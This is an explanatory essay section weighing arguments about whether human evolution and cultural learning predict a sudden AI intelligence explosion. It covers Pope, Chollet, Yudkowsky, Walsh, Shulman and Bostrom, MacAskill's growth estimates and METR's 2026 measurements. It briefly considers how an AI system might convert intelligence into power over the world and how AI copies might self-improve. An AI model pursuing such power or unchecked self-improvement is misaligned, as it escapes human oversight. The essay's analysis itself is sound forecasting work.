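Christiano's reply concerns what natural selection favoured, while Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, considers how much learning is lost between generations. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI capabilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. Most animals pass on mainly their genes, and almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Once our ancestors could pass on even a small share of what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate much faster than genes could change.

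Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, offers a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, about 120,000 adjustments remain for every one that natural selection makes, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

The figure depends on a guess about how much knowledge survives, and on the assumption that a change in one brain is equal to a change in the genes of a whole species. With a survival rate of one in ten million, culture would be only 120 times as fast. Even that would be an enormous acceleration, so the main point doesn't depend on the exact number.

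Pope argues that AI developers do not lose learning on a comparable scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training billions of small ones and deleting what they learned. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but its training also uses much more computing power than that of earlier models. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If a developer trains one model a year at that rate, all its earlier models together used about 29% as much computing power as the newest one. Even if the developer could reuse all of that work perfectly, it would gain much less than humans gained from culture.

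This is a strong argument about training, but AI systems may lose much of what they learn afterward. A model can work out a problem during a long task and retain none of what it learned once the task ends. Vinyals described this limitation when he remarked in The Decoder that current models can't learn from experience. If millions of copies could permanently share what each one learned, they might gain something closer to what our ancestors gained from culture. Whether the change would be sudden depends on how much of that experience is new, since many copies may solve the same problems.

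A related argument starts from the idea that humans are more capable than apes mainly because we are better at learning from one another. Herrmann's experiment supports this, since young children did much better than chimpanzees on social tasks but only about as well on physical ones. Our ancestors had little to gain from being good at learning culture until there was a stock of it to learn, and that stock couldn't grow without good learners. Language models don't have this problem, because developers trained them on human writing from the beginning. They should therefore improve gradually as they get better at using existing knowledge.

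However, the ability to use that knowledge might not improve gradually. A student who memorises a physics textbook may still be unable to solve problems until they understand how several ideas fit together. The argument also applies only while humans produce most new knowledge. Once AI systems produce a large share, the stock of knowledge they learn from grows with their own ability, and the feedback in the growth equation applies again.

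Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems do AI research or gather new data for their own training. For example, a system might become better at bioengineering by running experiments much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human transition. He also argues that we should study these processes directly, because the human case is no longer evidence about AI if we know why human progress accelerated and know that the cause is absent from AI development.

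### Can one mind improve itself?

François Chollet argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive for long on the sea floor. He also argues that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain wouldn't improve the whole system very much.

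Chollet also points out that no individual human has designed a mind more intelligent than their own. Civilisation as a whole may do so, but it already improves itself without an intelligence explosion. Science has far more researchers and better instruments than it had a century ago, yet in his view it progresses at a roughly constant rate. Improvements in one part of a system also run into limits elsewhere. As the number of researchers grows, for instance, each has to spend more time keeping up with the others' work.

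Yudkowsky answered Chollet in an essay later that year, and his case again centered on the comparison with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn what a child does, so human intelligence must depend on the brain as well as on culture. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their son. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never learned to talk.

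Chollet's evidence from science also isn't a complete test of self-improvement, because only the tools and the number of researchers have changed, while their brains have stayed the same. It's unclear whether science progresses at a constant rate, since that depends on how we measure progress. But Chollet is right that a better brain could still have to wait for experiments, materials and other people.

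An AI can learn some tasks with very little outside help. In 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules, without studying human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This was possible because a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each automatically. Drug research is different, because nobody can test millions of new drugs on patients in three days. An AI's ability to improve without help from civilisation therefore depends heavily on whether it can check its own results.

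In 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas developed the social side of Chollet's argument differently, arguing that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social, the result of many minds working together rather than one mind improving itself. This fits the history of cumulative culture well, but it isn't a reason to expect slow progress. AI systems can copy themselves and exchange long documents in seconds, so a society of them could form much faster than a human one. Similarly, in 1985 Solomonoff expected the parts of one large machine to cooperate far better than human scientists, who can share ideas only through speech and writing.

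### Is the human level a tipping point?

Walsh sees no reason why an intelligence explosion should begin when machines reach human level. Human intelligence covers a range on a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and it is unclear whether machines would have to pass the average person or the most intelligent one. Walsh objects that people assume what they need to prove when they say humans are special because only we can build machines that think. We might not be intelligent enough to build a machine that surpasses us, and even if we did, it might not be intelligent enough to start an explosion.

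He also separates skill at a task from skill at self-improvement. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them design better neural networks. Similarly, people find it easier to learn chess than to become better at learning in general. This was a fair description of AI systems at the time, but it is less convincing now that AI companies, including Anthropic, use their own models to write code and run experiments.

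A simpler reason the human level may matter is that humans currently do most of the research. Suppose that human researchers contribute 100 units of work a year. When AI systems contribute 1 unit, doubling their contribution increases the total by only 1%. When they contribute 100, doubling it increases the total by 50%, and when they contribute 10,000, doubling it almost doubles the total. The feedback becomes strong only once the machines' contribution is comparable to ours.

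This threshold is relative to humans, but it doesn't depend on a special property of the human mind. If there were ten times as many human researchers, AI systems would have to contribute ten times as much to reach it. They could reach it through numbers and speed, even if no single system were more intelligent than the best human. The change would be gradual in this example, so Walsh is right that we shouldn't expect a sudden jump at a particular level of intelligence.

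It is also unclear what happens above the human level. Yudkowsky thinks there is a lot of room for improvement, partly because most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He knows of no reason why progress should suddenly become much harder just after machines match us. Walsh answers that there is equally little reason to assume the limits lie far beyond us. Some problems will remain out of reach in any case. If solving a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. But machines often find good approximate solutions to such problems, and a mind doesn't have to solve all of them to be far better than ours at research.

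### How much a single case can show

Only one species has developed science, so we can't tell which features of its history were necessary and which were accidents. If five species had done so, and each had progressed slowly for millions of years and then very rapidly, we would have good reason to expect the same pattern again. But the rapid phase of human progress might have depended on hands, a stable climate or plants that were easy to farm.

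That one case isn't a random sample either. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss the argument that human-level AI must be achievable because unguided evolution produced human intelligence. They point out that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, and that every step towards it succeeded, even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion trillion.

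The same problem affects the speed of human evolution. Suppose the last step from apes to humans had to happen within ten million years, because the climate would later have prevented it. On one hypothesis the step takes 100 million years on average, and on another it takes 100 billion. Success within ten million years is rare in both cases, and about a thousand times rarer in the second. But on the planets where it did happen in time, it took an average of 4.9 million years on the first hypothesis and 5 million on the second. An observer on one of those planets couldn't tell from the time it took whether the step was easy or extraordinarily lucky.

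People disagree about how to reason about such cases. On one theory that Shulman and Bostrom consider, our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers would exist if it did. They also mention evidence that this selection effect distorts less. Crows and octopuses evolved complex behaviour separately from us, and we would exist even if they hadn't. This suggests that the early steps towards intelligence are fairly easy. We have no such evidence for the later steps, because no other lineage has developed science.

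Even if evolution showed that intelligence can rise quickly, control of the world might not follow. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but leopards in West African forests hunt and kill them, so a moderate advantage in intelligence can bring very little power. Humans came to dominate leopards by accumulating weapons and knowledge over many generations. An AI system would start with much of that knowledge, so it might not need as long, but it would still need some way to act in the world.

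### Evidence from AI research

The best recent arguments for an intelligence explosion don't depend on evolution. MacAskill compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast, which would mean a roughly 26-fold increase each year. He expects this growth to continue at least until AI matches human researchers, and predicts that AI will then produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

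Suppose that humans contribute 100 units of research this year and AI contributes 1, and that both continue to grow at these rates.

| Year | Human research | AI research | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 105 | 26 | 131 | 30% |
| 2 | 110 | 676 | 786 | 500% |

AI's share of total research goes from about 1% to 86% in two years. Someone who looked only at the total would see little warning in the first year. This pattern doesn't require a secret ingredient like the one Yudkowsky sees in human brains, since each kind of research grows at a constant rate.

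According to MacAskill, the computing power used to train AI grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, more efficient algorithms contribute a factor of about 3, and improvements after training, such as better ways of using tools, contribute another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of more than 30 times a year. But this is growth in the inputs to AI, and 30 times as much effective computing power doesn't mean 30 times as many discoveries. Some of the growth also comes from rising investment, which can't continue at this rate forever.

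Human research effort seems to be growing slightly too slowly to keep progress steady. Even at 5% a year, it would double only every 14 years, but Bloom and his colleagues estimated that the United States must double its effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate. A large addition of AI research could therefore speed up progress greatly, even if ideas continue to get harder to find.

METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic provides some direct evidence. It found that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Time horizons tend to grow exponentially when that index rises steadily, so a real acceleration of the index would mean that time horizons were growing faster than exponentially. In the growth model, that corresponds to a value of *a* above 1 on the scale of time horizons, but only if the AI systems' own work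 caused the acceleration. More money, staff or computing power could produce the same curve without any feedback.

A single increase in pace also doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. If AI tools double researchers' productivity once, progress might go from 10 points a year to 20 and stay there. In an explosion, it would continue to 40 and 80. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the pace over several successive periods and separate AI's contribution from that of investment. By September 2026, public models hadn't shown even a first increase in pace on Epoch's index, and Naam found that AI's progress on real research tasks at OpenAI was slower than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

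Heavy use of AI in research needn't speed it up much, either. Suppose programming takes 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 40%. If AI made the programming instantaneous, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before. MacAskill likewise expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. AI research lies in between, since many of its experiments run entirely on computers but the largest ones can occupy a data centre for months.
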